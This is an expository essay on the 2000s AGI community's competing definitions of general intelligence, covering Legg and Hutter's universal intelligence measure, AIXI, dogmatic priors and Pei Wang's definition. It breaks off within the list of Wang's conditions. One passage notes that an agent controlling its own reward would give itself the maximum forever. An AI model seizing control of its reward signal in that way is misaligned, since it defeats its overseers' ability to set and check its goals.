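# How the AGI community of the 2000s defined general intelligence, and where it disagreed

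## The AGI community and the question it asked

In the early 2000s, a small group of AI researchers adopted the name artificial general intelligence (AGI) for machines whose intelligence does not depend on a fixed list of tasks. No such machine existed at the time. They thought that AI had begun with the aim of building one and then dropped it, and they wanted to return to that aim. To do so, they had to ask what general intelligence is, a question most of their colleagues could ignore, and they gave several conflicting answers.

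The usual opposite of general intelligence is narrow AI, which can do specific tasks, but people must reprogram it before it can do others. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, is the standard example. It could not have played draughts unless somebody wrote new code for it.

### From thinking machines to specialised programs

The founders of AI in the 1950s and 1960s hoped to build thinking machines with something like the range of the human mind. An early attempt, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's General Problem Solver, split a goal into subgoals until each was small enough for a simple rule of thumb. It could solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs, and sums in which letters stand for digits. But it learned nothing from solving them, so Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin, in *Artificial General Intelligence* (2007), would not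 count these puzzles as really general problems.

Later efforts were bigger. In the mid-1980s Doug Lenat began the Cyc project, whose staff typed human common sense into a database as statements of formal logic. The Japanese government pursued its Fifth Generation Computer Systems programme for much of the same decade. Neither project produced a general intelligence, though Cyc yielded a useful store of knowledge.

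Most AI researchers were already moving away from general intelligence and toward domain-specific problems. Pei Wang, in *Artificial General Intelligence* (2007), an online introduction that shares its title with Goertzel and Pennachin's book, dates this shift to the 1970s and 1980s and attributes it partly to the difficulty of the original problem. In *What Should AGI Learn From AI & CogSci?*, Wang, Steunebrink and Thórisson think that cognitive science also all but abandoned its core subject.

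The shift had good arguments behind it. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, in a leading textbook, observed that researchers now built on existing theories, backed their claims with theorems or hard experimental evidence, and worked on real applications instead of toy examples. Wang and Goertzel quote this verdict in the *Introduction* to their 2012 collection *Theoretical Foundations of Artificial General Intelligence* and accept part of it. They acknowledge the practical achievements but argue that the growing number of results in narrow domains had brought researchers little closer to a general-purpose system, because the field had broken into fragments that were hard, perhaps impossible, to reunite.

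Goertzel and Pennachin had claimed, more specifically, that the best possible planner and the best possible language system, each built on its own, would often fail as parts of a future mind. They thought the best way to build one aspect of a mind in isolation is very different from the best way to build it inside an integrated system. If they were right, decades of excellent narrow work could produce almost no progress on the general problem. Goertzel later called a broader version of this idea the core AGI hypothesis.

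They cited cognitive theory and practical experience, which is rather thin support at this stage. The failures of the big general projects were practical experience too, and most of the field had taken them as a warning against ambition. Goertzel and Pennachin drew a different lesson from the Fifth Generation programme. They thought its planners had tried to engineer a mind without a theory of one, and that a sound theory had to come first. They may well be right, but the programme's failure is consistent with both readings.

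Some senior figures in mainstream AI shared the objectors' unease. Marvin Minsky, one of the field's founders, complained in an interview published in 2000 that it had produced "collections of dumb specialists in small domains", and Goertzel and Pennachin opened their preface with his words. Wang dates a wider revival of calls for general-purpose systems, from both inside and outside mainstream AI, to roughly 2004–2007.

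### How the name arose

The earliest use of "artificial general intelligence" that Goertzel knows of is in Mark Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), written for a poster at the Fifth Foresight Conference on Molecular Nanotechnology. The paper warned that molecular manufacturing and advanced AI could set off an unstable arms race. Gubrud defined "advanced artificial general intelligence" as systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and can do essentially any industrial or military job that would otherwise need a human mind. Such systems need not be conscious or resemble a brain, as long as they can replace people in tasks such as running a mine or planning a battle.

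Around 2002, Goertzel and Pennachin were editing a collection of chapters on ambitious AI projects and needed a title. Their working title was "Real AI", which Goertzel knew would annoy people because narrow AI is also real in its own way. According to his August 2011 blog post *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, he emailed friends for suggestions, and Shane Legg, a researcher who had once worked for him, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel did not love it, but nobody had offered anything better. He learned of Gubrud's paper only some years later.

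These are recollections, but a document from the time supports them. On 22 August 2002 Peter Voss, one of the contributors, published his chapter, *Essentials of general intelligence*, online. The chapter (Voss, 2002) already uses "AGI" throughout, but gives the book's title as *Real AI: New Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*. Legg's phrase was therefore in the subtitle at that point, and later became the title. In *The road to AGI*, DeepMind, which Legg later co-founded, credits him with coining the phrase. It is more accurate to say that Gubrud used it first, Legg proposed it afresh about five years later, and Goertzel spread it.

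The existing alternative was "strong AI", which the futurist Ray Kurzweil used for much the same thing. Goertzel and Pennachin objected that the natural opposite of "strong" is "weak", an odd and slightly insulting word for a program like Deep Blue, and that philosophers already used "strong AI" for a different idea. That idea, discussed by John Searle, is that a machine that behaves as if it has a mind really has one.

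The book came out in hardcover on 30 November 2006 and electronically on 17 January 2007, according to the page for it on the website of its publisher, Springer. The copyright page has 2007, and Goertzel gave the date as 2005 in the 2011 post and again in *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023). The authors wrote most of the material in 2002 and 2003.

### A workshop, a conference and a journal

Goertzel told Luke Muehlhauser, in *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013), that one of his main goals was to make it easier to attract money and collaborators for his own projects, although he also wanted to encourage other people's. The push for a community came largely from Bruce Klein, a futurist interested mainly in human immortality. Goertzel had persuaded him that AGI was a good way to achieve it. Klein tried to raise money from investors, had little success, and concluded that AGI needed a higher profile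 first.

The result was a workshop in Bethesda, Maryland, on 20 and 21 May 2006. About 40 researchers attended for free, and the two organisers, mostly Klein, covered the costs. Goertzel left convinced that many AI researchers privately wanted to build general systems but kept quiet to protect their reputations. The proceedings, Goertzel and Wang's *Advances in Artificial General Intelligence* (2007), open with replies to common doubts about AGI research, including that general intelligence does not exist and that AGI is nothing but hype. They also include a survey by Legg and Marcus Hutter of some 70 published definitions of intelligence. In the preface, Goertzel announced that the "AGI Winter" was thawing.

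A full conference followed at the University of Memphis on 1–3 March 2008, and the series has run every year since. Wang, Goertzel and Franklin (2008) edited the proceedings, *Artificial General Intelligence 2008*. The *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence* began in 2009 under Wang, who chose to publish a small number of good papers. In October 2009 some of the community held another workshop to draft a roadmap, with requirements for a general system and tests of progress towards one.

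Goertzel insisted that the conferences stay neutral between approaches. Earlier discussions of human-level AI, he thought, had tended to tie the goal to one favourite method, and he wanted to separate the two. The main people did in fact differ a good deal in method:

- Goertzel, a mathematician by training, was designing Novamente, a system that combined techniques from several branches of AI.
- Pennachin, a software developer, was its other chief architect and co-edited the founding book.
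- Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University in Philadelphia, had developed NARS, a reasoning system with its own logic for uncertain knowledge.
- Voss was building a prototype out of cooperating neural-network methods, and he aimed first at roughly the abilities of an animal.
- Hutter worked from mathematics, and his agent AIXI is a theoretical ideal that no computer can run.
- Jürgen Schmidhuber, also a theorist, described the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites its own code once it has proved that the change will help.
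- Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote a chapter of more than a hundred pages that set out a theory of thought in layers, with a design for self-improving AI on top.
- Legg, the only one of the eight with no chapter in the book, went on to work with Hutter on a formal measure of intelligence.

### The g in AGI

Part of the name's appeal for Goertzel was its echo of the "g factor" in psychology. When psychologists give many people many different mental tests, the scores tend to rise and fall together. Someone with a large vocabulary will, on average, also do better than most at number series. The g factor is the single quantity that best accounts for this overlap, and IQ tests are attempts to estimate it. In the simplest model, a person's score on test *i* is

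score*ᵢ* = *aᵢ* × *g* + *sᵢ*

Here *g* is the person's general factor, *aᵢ* is the test's "loading", or how strongly its score depends on *g*, and *sᵢ* is everything specific to that test, including luck. If scores and *g* are standardized, and the *s* terms are uncorrelated with *g* and with each other, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. For instance, loadings of 0.8 and 0.7 give a correlation of 0.56.

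Not all psychologists accept that g captures intelligence. Howard Gardner proposed that human intelligence consists largely of separate abilities: linguistic, logical-mathematical, musical, bodily, spatial, interpersonal, intrapersonal, naturalist and existential. Robert Sternberg divided it into specific mental skills, the ability to learn from experience, and the ability to understand and work within a context. Goertzel and Pennachin reviewed all three accounts in their opening chapter and settled on a mixture of them. They wrote that a person with poor social intuition and strong logic could in principle work out a difficult social problem, but slowly and clumsily, while someone with good social intuition would see the answer immediately. They guessed that an AGI with similarly limited resources would also combine a general ability with specialised ones.

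However, g is of limited use for defining machine intelligence because it is a statistic about how people differ from one another. A single machine considered alone has no g. The statistic can show that some common influence lies behind people's scores, but not what that influence is or how to build it. Goertzel conceded in 2023 that psychologists still dispute what IQ tests measure, and that animal psychology offers no clear way to decide whether cats are smarter than dogs. He took from psychology the suggestion that one broad ability might lie behind many different performances, but the definition had to come from elsewhere.

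### "General" or "human-level"

While the book was in preparation, other AI researchers started holding small workshops on "Human-Level Intelligence". Goertzel and Pennachin welcomed these in their preface but thought "general" was a more sensible word, partly because the systems in the book did not necessarily imitate the human brain. They also argued that humans are so much better at some tasks than others that "human-level" is very hard to define for a machine with a very different design. They added that Hutter and Schmidhuber had already characterised general intelligence mathematically, without referring to humans.

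The first reason is weak, because "human-level" need not mean "human-like". In the Polyscheme project, which Wang listed in a June 2007 version of his introduction, Nick Cassimatis called a system human-level if it could solve the same kinds of problems and draw the same kinds of inferences as people, whatever mechanisms it used. Gubrud's definition also did not require human-like mechanisms.

The point about unevenness is harder to answer. A pocket calculator is far above human level at arithmetic and far below it at everything else, and there is no obvious way to combine those abilities into a single level. Goertzel made this point again in 2023, arguing that by the time a machine matches people at everything, it will probably be far beyond them at many things, and "human-level" will be a strange description of it. The term also leaves out general intelligence below the human level. Voss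 regarded general intelligence as a continuum that runs from hard-wired responses through the flexible learning of a dog up to human thought, and his prototype would hardly have fit in a field with "human-level" in its name.

Still, the human standard has an advantage that Goertzel and Pennachin passed over quickly. People exist, so one can compare a machine with them task by task. "General" provides no such reference point until someone specifies what a system must be general over, and how general it must be. The word was also not meant literally. Wang and Goertzel explained in 2007 that an AGI need not be able to solve every kind of problem, but should have the potential to solve any problem in any domain, given the right experience. Wang notes that nobody in the field had ever proposed a machine that solves everything.

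### Agents, environments and goals

Most of the definitions below share a few terms. An agent is anything that chooses actions. Its environment is whatever it acts on and gets information from. After each action, the environment returns an observation and, in the formal definitions, a reward, which is a number that measures how well things are going. For a chess program, an action is a move and an observation is the opponent's reply. The reward might be 1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw, and 0 for a loss or for any move that doesn't end the game.

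A goal is an outcome that the agent acts to bring about. One can try to express a goal as rewards by choosing the numbers so that the agent that collects the most reward also achieves the goal. Voss allowed for goals that a designer wires in, goals that someone sets from outside, and goals that the system generates for itself. Rewards that come from the environment suit self-generated goals least well.

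Chess also shows why success in one environment proves little. With only a handful of piece types and fixed rules, chess is much more predictable than the world people live in. A narrow system typically relies on that kind of regularity, and someone usually has to reconfigure it if the task or setting changes even slightly. The AGI researchers wanted to know what an agent must have to do well with goals and environments that its designers never had in mind.

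### No common definition

In their preface, Goertzel and Pennachin loosely described AGI as systems that understand and control themselves reasonably well, can solve many kinds of hard problem in many settings, and can learn to deal with problems unknown to them when they were built. In the opening chapter they went further and described the machine as having "its own thoughts, worries, feelings". Nothing in Hutter's AIXI corresponds to a worry, yet they praised his work as a meaningful formal statement of the field's ultimate goal, so they evidently did not treat their own descriptions as requirements.

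Wang sorted the AGI projects of 2007 into five categories by what each tried to reproduce. Hugo de Garis, who planned to evolve thousands of neural-network modules and wire them together, wanted to reproduce the structure of the brain. The psychologists behind ACT-R wanted to match human behaviour, and the Cyc team wanted practical capability. Novamente was among the projects meant to reproduce a set of mental functions, such as memory and planning, while AIXI and NARS were attempts to capture general principles of rationality. Wang thinks these goals are related, but that the best way to reach one is usually a poor way to reach the others.

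Goertzel and Pennachin did not impose a common understanding of intelligence on the book's contributors. They asked only that each be clear about the concept behind their own work, reasoning that researchers were still discovering which notion would serve AGI best. The book's definitions therefore differ substantially. AIXI and its time-limited variant are the most intelligent programs in the volume by the definition the editors preferred, the ability to achieve complex goals in complex environments, but they are not intelligent at all by Wang's definition.

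## Intelligence as achieving goals in many environments

Goertzel and Pennachin preferred to define intelligence as "the ability to achieve complex goals in complex environments", which corrects an older definition. In a book on robotics, Winkless and Browning had described intelligence as "the ability to behave appropriately under unpredictable conditions". Goertzel and Pennachin liked this because it excludes chess programs, whose conditions are very predictable. A definition from a textbook on automata includes chess programs. Under that definition, an automaton is intelligent if, after training in some context, it acts correctly on new data from the same context, and any good narrow system does that.

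The problem with the robotics definition is that somebody has to judge what is appropriate and what is unpredictable. Goertzel and Pennachin replaced appropriate behaviour with achieving goals, such as food, status or survival, and treated unpredictable conditions as one thing that makes a goal complex. They admitted that an observer still has to decide what is complex. A creature that lived inside stars, or in ten dimensions, might find the human world as predictable as people find chess.

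Ordinary cases raise the same problem. Arithmetic on a calculator is more complex than recognising a friend's face if complexity is measured by human effort, but simpler if it is measured by the programming required at the time. The definition also doesn't settle whether one very complex goal outweighs fifty moderately complex ones, and so whether Deep Blue is more intelligent than a dog.

### One sentence from 70 definitions

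Legg and Hutter wanted a definition without these gaps, and they started from existing ones. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) lists 18 definitions from dictionaries, encyclopedias and groups of experts, 35 from psychologists and 18 from AI researchers, including Goertzel, Wang and Voss. They noticed three recurring features: intelligence is a property of an individual agent that interacts with an environment, it is related to the agent's success at some goal, and it depends on how well the agent can adapt to different goals and environments. They combined these into one sentence, in which intelligence is a measure of how well an agent can "achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

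They were selecting from the definitions as well as summarizing them. The psychologist Lewis Terman's entry, "the ability to carry on abstract thinking", mentions no goal or environment. Legg and Hutter reply that their definition implies abilities such as learning and understanding, because an agent needs them to succeed in many environments. The same reply would cover abstract thinking, but not the limits on time, speed, computation or resources mentioned in the four AI researchers' definitions. Legg and Hutter left that condition out on purpose, while Wang thought it essential.

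Their sentence also replaces Goertzel's word "complex" with a reference to a wide range of environments. An agent may do well in some environments and badly in others, so measuring this ability requires a rule for combining the results.

### Building the formula

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) turned the sentence into mathematics one part at a time. The agent, written *π*, is any rule for choosing the next action based on the history so far, possibly with some randomness. Its inner workings do not matter, so a person pressing buttons on a keyboard would qualify.

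Legg and Hutter use reward to set an agent's goal. They considered building a goal into the agent, but then each agent would have only one. Explaining the goal in words would exclude agents that don't understand language, such as dogs and most machines. Reward avoids both problems. A dog trainer, for example, can give treats for any trick, even if treats are all the dog ever wants.

An environment, written *μ*, is a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward based on everything that has happened so far. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two 50-cent coins are tossed, and keeps both coins if the guess is right. With fair coins the best guess is always one head, but a good player will change strategy if the coins turn out to be biased.

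The next part is the total reward an agent can expect, and the difficulty is deciding how long to wait before comparing totals. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 in every cycle, while another explores for 80 cycles at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1.0 in every cycle. After 100 cycles the first leads by 90 to 36, but after 1,000 the second leads by 936 to 900. The usual remedy is to discount later rewards at a fixed rate. At a rate of 0.95 per cycle, however, an agent plans only about 20 cycles ahead, and whatever the rate, some tasks require planning further ahead. Legg and Hutter instead allowed only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1. The expected total, *V*, then lies between 0 and 1, and the balance between early and late rewards is part of each environment's description.

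Legg and Hutter took the "wide range" to be every such environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate. Many of the excluded environments have no finite description, and most have little structure for an agent to learn. They assume with this restriction that the real world is also computable, or nearly so. They defend the restriction by pointing out that no known law of physics is uncomputable in the relevant sense.

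That leaves infinitely many environments, which cannot all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter gave more weight to simpler ones, and measured simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, *K*. This is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces an object on some fixed universal computer, the reference machine. A string of a trillion zeros has a low complexity, because a short loop can print it. A long irregular string usually has no description much shorter than itself. Each additional bit halves an environment's weight, since a bit has two possible values. The whole formula is

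Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*)

where the sum runs over all the environments. Υ (upsilon) is the agent's universal intelligence.

The case for favouring simplicity rests on Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Legg and Hutter illustrate it with an IQ question that asks what follows 2, 4, 6, 8. Most people answer 10, but the formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also produces those four numbers, and its fifth value is 58. IQ tests mark 10 as correct, which suggests that people regard the preference for simple explanations as part of intelligence. For a measure to reward that preference on average, it must give simple environments more weight.

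The weights depend on an environment's complexity, which is different from its difficulty. An environment full of intricate patterns is complex, but it is still easy if it gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does.

The formula gives less weight to more complex environments, whereas Goertzel defined intelligence by success in complex environments. An environment that takes 100 bits to describe has a weight below 10⁻³⁰. Neither side made much of this difference. Goertzel and Pennachin thought the two definitions might coincide if the terms were defined suitably, and Legg and Hutter noted that Goertzel expected his own system, given enough resources, to rank arbitrarily high in the ordering of agents behind their formula.

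### What the weights decide

In a toy case with three environments, a specialist gets full reward in environment A and none in the other two, while a generalist gets half the possible reward in each. The specialist scores higher only if A has more than half the total weight.

| Environment | Specialist's reward | Generalist's reward | Complexity and weight | Reversed complexity and weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
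| A | 1 | 0.5 | 1 bit: 0.5 | 3 bits: 0.125 |
| B | 0 | 0.5 | 2 bits: 0.25 | 2 bits: 0.25 |
| C | 0 | 0.5 | 3 bits: 0.125 | 1 bit: 0.5 |

With the first set of weights, the specialist scores 0.5 and the generalist scores 0.5 × (0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125) = 0.4375, so the specialist wins. If the complexities are reversed, the specialist's score falls to 0.125 while the generalist's stays at 0.4375, even though neither agent has changed.

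The first result shows the bias towards simple environments, since an agent that masters the simplest environment and fails in all others can outscore one that copes everywhere. Legg and Hutter give Deep Blue a very low score, but only because chess is a fairly complex environment and so has a small weight. They compare it with a very basic learner that records which rewards followed which actions, takes the best-looking action 90% of the time and otherwise acts at random. This learner would be hopeless at chess, but it outscores Deep Blue because it can exploit easy patterns in a huge number of simple environments. Legg and Hutter wanted this ranking, and it seems right for chess, but the toy case shows that not every specialist would rank below a more general agent.

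The second result shows that the measure depends on the reference machine. Complexity is the length of a program, which depends on the language. A machine with a built-in instruction for environment C makes C simple. The effect is limited because any universal machine can imitate any other by using a translation program. If that program is *c* bits long, complexities rise by at most *c* bits. But adding *c* bits to an environment's complexity divides its weight by 2 to the power *c*. In the toy case, a shift of only two bits, or a factor of four in weight, was enough to reverse the outcome.

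The generalist's score stayed the same because it did equally well in every environment. Legg and Hutter used similar reasoning to predict that switching between simple reference machines would make little difference for highly intelligent machines that cope with many environments. The agent with the highest score is the obvious test of that prediction.

### AIXI and its bounded variant

That agent is AIXI, which Hutter had described several years before. Its place at the top is no independent evidence for the formula, because Legg and Hutter derived the formula from an ordering of agents that Hutter had built around AIXI. In each cycle, AIXI would do the following:

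1. Take every computable environment, with a starting weight of 2^(−*K*(*μ*)).
2. Multiply each weight by the probability that the environment gives to everything observed so far, considering the actions taken. An environment that the history rules out drops to zero.
3. Work out the future reward to expect from each possible action, averaging over the environments by their new weights and assuming that every later choice will be the best one available.
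4. Take the best action, observe the result, and start again.

The coin game illustrates the second step. Suppose the only two environments are one with fair coins and one with two-headed coins, and the second takes three more bits to describe, so it starts with an eighth of the weight of the first. Guessing one head has an expected value of about 44 cents, against 33 cents for guessing two, so AIXI guesses one. Then two heads come up. Fair coins do this a quarter of the time and two-headed coins always do it, so the odds in favor of fair coins fall from 8:1 to 2:1. Guessing two heads is now worth 50 cents and guessing one only 33, so AIXI switches after a single toss.

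The third step matters when actions have delayed effects. In another of Legg and Hutter's examples, an agent at the bottom of a playground slide can rest for a tiny reward, or climb for none and then slide down for a larger reward. Over two cycles, climbing and sliding earns more than five times as much as resting. An agent that considers only the next reward will rest, except when it climbs by accident.

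Nobody can build AIXI, because no program can compute *K* for every environment. Even if *K* were known, the calculation in the third step would be far too large to carry out.

AIXItl is Hutter's attempt to make the idea work with finite computation. It considers only programs of at most *l* bits and gives each of them at most *t* steps per cycle. Goertzel and Pennachin describe a simplified system of this kind, made up of a data store, a main program and a meta-program. In every cycle, the meta-program records the system's state and sensory input in the data store. It then searches all programs within the length limit for the one with the highest expected score on that data, and installs it as the new main program. Hutter proved that AIXItl is as intelligent as any program within its limits, up to constant factors.

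Those constants are large because they include the work of trying all the other programs. With *l* at 1,000 bits, the equivalent of 125 characters of text, there are about 10³⁰¹ programs to try, and any program worth finding would surely be much longer.

Goertzel and Pennachin nevertheless concluded from Hutter's work that, if intelligence means maximising some function of a system's behaviour, creating AGI is basically a problem of saving space and time. This is correct, but it offers little guidance. A program that followed every line of play to the end of the game would play perfect chess, so chess too is only a problem of efficiency, yet it took decades of work. They also recognised that most AGI theorists saw little practical relevance in results that assume massive computing resources. Schmidhuber's OOPS was the most promising attempt they knew of to make such theory practical. It alternates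 between candidate programs instead of running them one after another, and it stores solutions for reuse. It had solved the Towers of Hanoi, which the General Problem Solver could solve decades earlier.

The limits *l* and *t* apply to the agent and have no counterpart in the measure. As *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) notes, universal intelligence does not account for the agent's computation. Legg and Hutter accepted this openly. The philosopher Ned Block had imagined a machine that passes for intelligent by looking up every answer in a gigantic table, and they replied that they do not care how an agent works if it succeeds in enough environments. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, later proved that a table can get arbitrarily close to the maximum score if it stores what AIXI would do for long enough, whatever it does afterwards. By contrast, *A Quantitative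 Definition of Intelligence* (2026) measures the computational capacity behind goal achievement without specifying any goals, and distinguishes a lookup table from an algorithm with identical outputs.

### Bad priors and the search for a natural machine

In 2007, Legg and Hutter acknowledged that changing the reference machine could change the ranking of agents, though they still listed objectivity among the measure's virtues. In 2015, Jan Leike and Hutter, whose main result concerns the reference machine, called the score "entirely subjective".

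Their proof uses what they call a dogmatic prior. For any policy that a computer can follow, such as always pressing the same button, they construct an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows the policy but never gives any reward after the first deviation. Leike and Hutter call that outcome hell. They show that some reference machine makes this environment very simple, which gives it a high prior weight. If that weight is 99%, deviating from the policy can bring an expected reward of at most 0.01. As long as AIXI expects more than that from pressing the button, it will keep pressing it. It will never discover that hell isn't real, because it would have to deviate to find out. In a task where the agent earns a point for each bit it predicts correctly, a suitable dogmatic prior can hold AIXI to one correct bit in three, which is worse than guessing.

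An AIXI with such a prior can score arbitrarily close to the minimum when an ordinary reference machine supplies the weights. Leike and Hutter call this corollary "Some AIXIs are Stupid". They can also make an unchanged AIXI score badly by giving nearly all the weight to an environment where taking AIXI's first action brings punishment forever and any other first action brings reward forever. AIXI then scores almost 0, and any agent that starts differently scores almost 1. Under the dogmatic construction, even an agent that does nothing scores close to the maximum on some reference machine. So Legg and Hutter's prediction about highly intelligent agents fails unless something excludes the contrived machines.

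The choice of machine matters much less in pure prediction, where the number of mistakes has a bound that depends on the complexity of the sequence, so a poor choice adds only a limited number of mistakes. An agent that acts is worse off because its prior can keep it away from the experience that would correct the prior. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), adds a "Gödel prior" under which AIXItl, the bounded variant, takes no action at all.

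Leike and Hutter agree that these machines are unnatural, but "natural" is hard to define. Markus Müller had tried to define it by looking for a stable distribution over all universal machines, based on how easily they simulate one another, but no such distribution exists. One could also require that the chosen machine and some standard machine can simulate each other with short programs. This would exclude elaborate dogmas but might well allow simple ones, because a policy like pressing one button takes very few bits to describe. Somebody would also still have to choose the standard machine.

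Averaging over all universal machines still requires choosing one. Young (2026), in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, proves that a weighted average of the priors from all universal machines is itself the prior of some universal machine, so choosing the weights amounts to choosing a machine. Young studies learning from data, where the starting weights matter less as the data accumulate, but a definition of intelligence has no data to correct its weights.

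A more modest solution is to agree on a reference machine. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) suggests a "Schelling point", an option that people can settle on because it stands out. This would make scores comparable, as agreeing on Greenwich did for longitudes. However, the choice of machine can reverse the ranking of two agents, whereas the choice of meridian does not affect the distances between cities.

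The agent's problems have better remedies than the measure's. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that more exploration reduces AIXI's failures. One method is Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks an environment at random according to its current weights and acts for a while as if that environment were the real one. Leike and Hutter discuss another, BayesExp, whose average reward over time approaches the best possible, whichever machine is chosen. To achieve this, it takes exploratory actions that it expects to be extremely harmful or dangerous. Even with more exploration, AIXI's score would still depend on weights that somebody had to choose.

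### Whether simple worlds should count for more

One could reject the preference for simplicity even with a perfectly natural machine. In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, the economists Dominitz and Manski (2025) welcome judging decisions across a wide range of environments but reject Occam's razor. They find "simplicity" vague and know of no serious basis for believing that simpler environments are more likely to be the true ones. They grant that machine learning has arguments for simplicity, but these concern computation and how well predictions carry over to new data.

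Legg and Hutter could answer that their weights reward good reasoning and need not describe the actual world. In one of their examples, a questioner offers you twenty $10 notes one at a time, and you get each note if you say yes. By the thirteenth note, yes is clearly the intelligent answer, even if the questioner secretly plans to shoot anyone who says yes to that one. A dim player who says no survives by luck, which a sensible measure should not reward. But Legg and Hutter give the harmless questioner more weight than the murderous one because the harmless one is simpler, so this defence relies on the principle that Dominitz and Manski reject.

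Leaving the weights out doesn't work either. Decision theory, which Dominitz and Manski favour, begins by removing dominated options, those that are never better than some alternative and sometimes worse. Leike and Hutter prove that this step removes nothing when the range includes all computable environments. For any two agents that act differently, there is an environment that rewards the first forever for its action at the point where they differ and gives the second no reward from then on. No agent therefore dominates any other, and the ranking depends entirely on the weights. Anyone who rejects Occam's razor has to find other weights or a smaller set of environments. Goertzel later proposed weights fitted to the environments a system is likely to meet.

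People who want to use the measure end up making such choices anyway. *Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025), on the energy efficiency of intelligent systems, adopts Legg and Hutter's formula, calls it "practically uncomputable", and substitutes a finite list of tasks, each with a weight and a score between 0 and 1. The list is a longer version of the toy case's table, and the ranking still depends on who writes it. Legg and Hutter had hoped for a more principled test that would sample environments at random and replace *K* with a computable measure that also counts running time. José Hernández-Orallo's C-Test already did something similar for letter sequences such as a, d, g, j, but it tests only prediction and inference, not action.

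Definitions based on reward also make it hard to compare people with machines. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, judges several definitions by four criteria from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, which are closeness to ordinary usage, exactness, scientific fruitfulness and simplicity. Reward-based definitions do very well on simplicity. But if a person and an AI system play the same puzzle game, the system may pursue only the score while the person plays partly for fun, and nobody can measure the enjoyment and add it to the points. A low score for a person could therefore mean a lack of ability or a lack of interest. Legg and Hutter did not know how well people would do, and wondered whether the human brain is so specialised that some learning algorithms would do nearly as well.

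Chen's other objections are weaker. One is that definitions like Legg and Hutter's are too broad, because some viruses infect several species, tardigrades survive freezing and high pressure, and jumping spiders adapt their hunting to their prey, yet few people consider them very intelligent. This may count against their one-sentence definition, but hardly against the formula. Surviving cold helps in very few computable environments, and a tardigrade would presumably do no better than chance at the coin game. Chen also thinks that such definitions undervalue planning, but the formula counts total reward, and an agent that never plans will earn less because it stays at the bottom of the slide.

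### Goals that nobody has fixed

These criticisms all accept that intelligence is success at something. In *Open Ended Intelligence*, Weinbaum and Veitas (2015) hold that defining a goal means defining a problem, and that general intelligence begins earlier, when an agent forms or identifies its problems. They argue that a universal goal covering all others would be absurd, because any action that served some of them would harm the rest. So an agent needs a particular point of view before it can act intelligently, and the definition assumes it already has one.

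Weinbaum and Veitas make a similar complaint about the agent and its environment. The definition presupposes a clear boundary between the two, although such boundaries also have to develop. It also treats the environment as something the agent can discover but not fundamentally change. They think this leaves out cases where two agents meet without knowing each other's goals, and the goals themselves take shape during the encounter. They therefore propose to regard intelligence as a process of self-organisation, which they call open-ended intelligence, in which agents, goals and a meaningful world come into being together. One of their examples is a baby learning to talk, since at first nothing it says is clear.

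A defender can reply that Legg and Hutter fix only the instruction to collect reward, and leave the agent to find out what brings it. In a rich environment, an agent may have to set itself many intermediate goals that no designer thought of. Legg and Hutter also considered the possibility of intelligence without any goal, and replied that it would be unobservable and of no practical consequence. Their definition allows an environment to be any computable process, including one that contains other computable agents whose aims shift as they interact. The gap is narrower than Weinbaum and Veitas suggest, but it exists because AIXI is not computable, so a world with a second AIXI in it falls outside the range that the first one considers.

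The answers are less convincing on where the ultimate goal comes from. Legg and Hutter concede that the universe does not assign rewards to particular agents, and that a more accurate model would have a separate goal system that interprets the state of the world. For convenience, they made this system part of the environment. They could not put it under the agent's control, because an agent with complete control over its own reward would give itself the maximum forever. The formula can therefore compare agents once they have a goal, but it does not explain how they acquire one. That is reasonable for a measure, but a serious omission in a full theory of general intelligence. Weinbaum and Veitas's concept of open-ended intelligence is an attempt to supply this explanation, but it provides no way to rank two systems, and they accept that it "can never be spoken of clearly".

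## Intelligence as adapting with too little knowledge and too few resources

Legg and Hutter's formula ranks agents by the reward they can expect, however they earn it. Pei Wang started from the difference between conventional programs and people. A conventional program does one thing in a way its designer worked out beforehand, while people constantly face problems they don't fully understand and have no time to work through, and still get by. Wang thinks "intelligence" means this ability, so his definition describes the conditions a system works under and how it copes with them, without setting a score to reach.

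### The definition and its conditions

Wang (2006), in *Artificial Intelligence*, described intelligence as a general-purpose capability of "adaptation to the environment when working with insufficient knowledge and resources". Wang (2019), in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, called it an information-processing system's capacity "to adapt to its environment while operating with insufficient knowledge and resources". He credits the later wording to a 1995 paper, so the definition is slightly older than the name AGI and has hardly changed. The later version omits "general-purpose", but the condition of openness, explained below, has the same effect.

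A system has sufficient knowledge for a problem if it knows a procedure that solves the problem perfectly, and sufficient resources if it has the time and memory to run that procedure. A pupil doing long multiplication has both. In chess, the procedure is known, but no computer has the resources to follow every line of play to the end. Someone choosing a career has neither the procedure nor the time.

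Wang spells out this shortage as three conditions: the system must be finite, work in real time and be open. An early version of the definition also required it to be ampliative and self-organised. A night receptionist in a small hotel meets all five:

- Finite: the receptionist can remember and do only so much at once, and has to decide what deserves attention. This rules out theoretical agents with unlimited memory, and also programs that simply use up their memory without managing it.
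- Real-time: the phone rings while a guest is checking in, and a taxi that comes after the guest's flight has left is worthless. A program that takes the next job only when it has finished the last one, however long that takes, fails this condition.
- Open: a guest may want a vet for a parrot, or may flatly contradict the booking. A check-in kiosk with a menu of six requests is not open.
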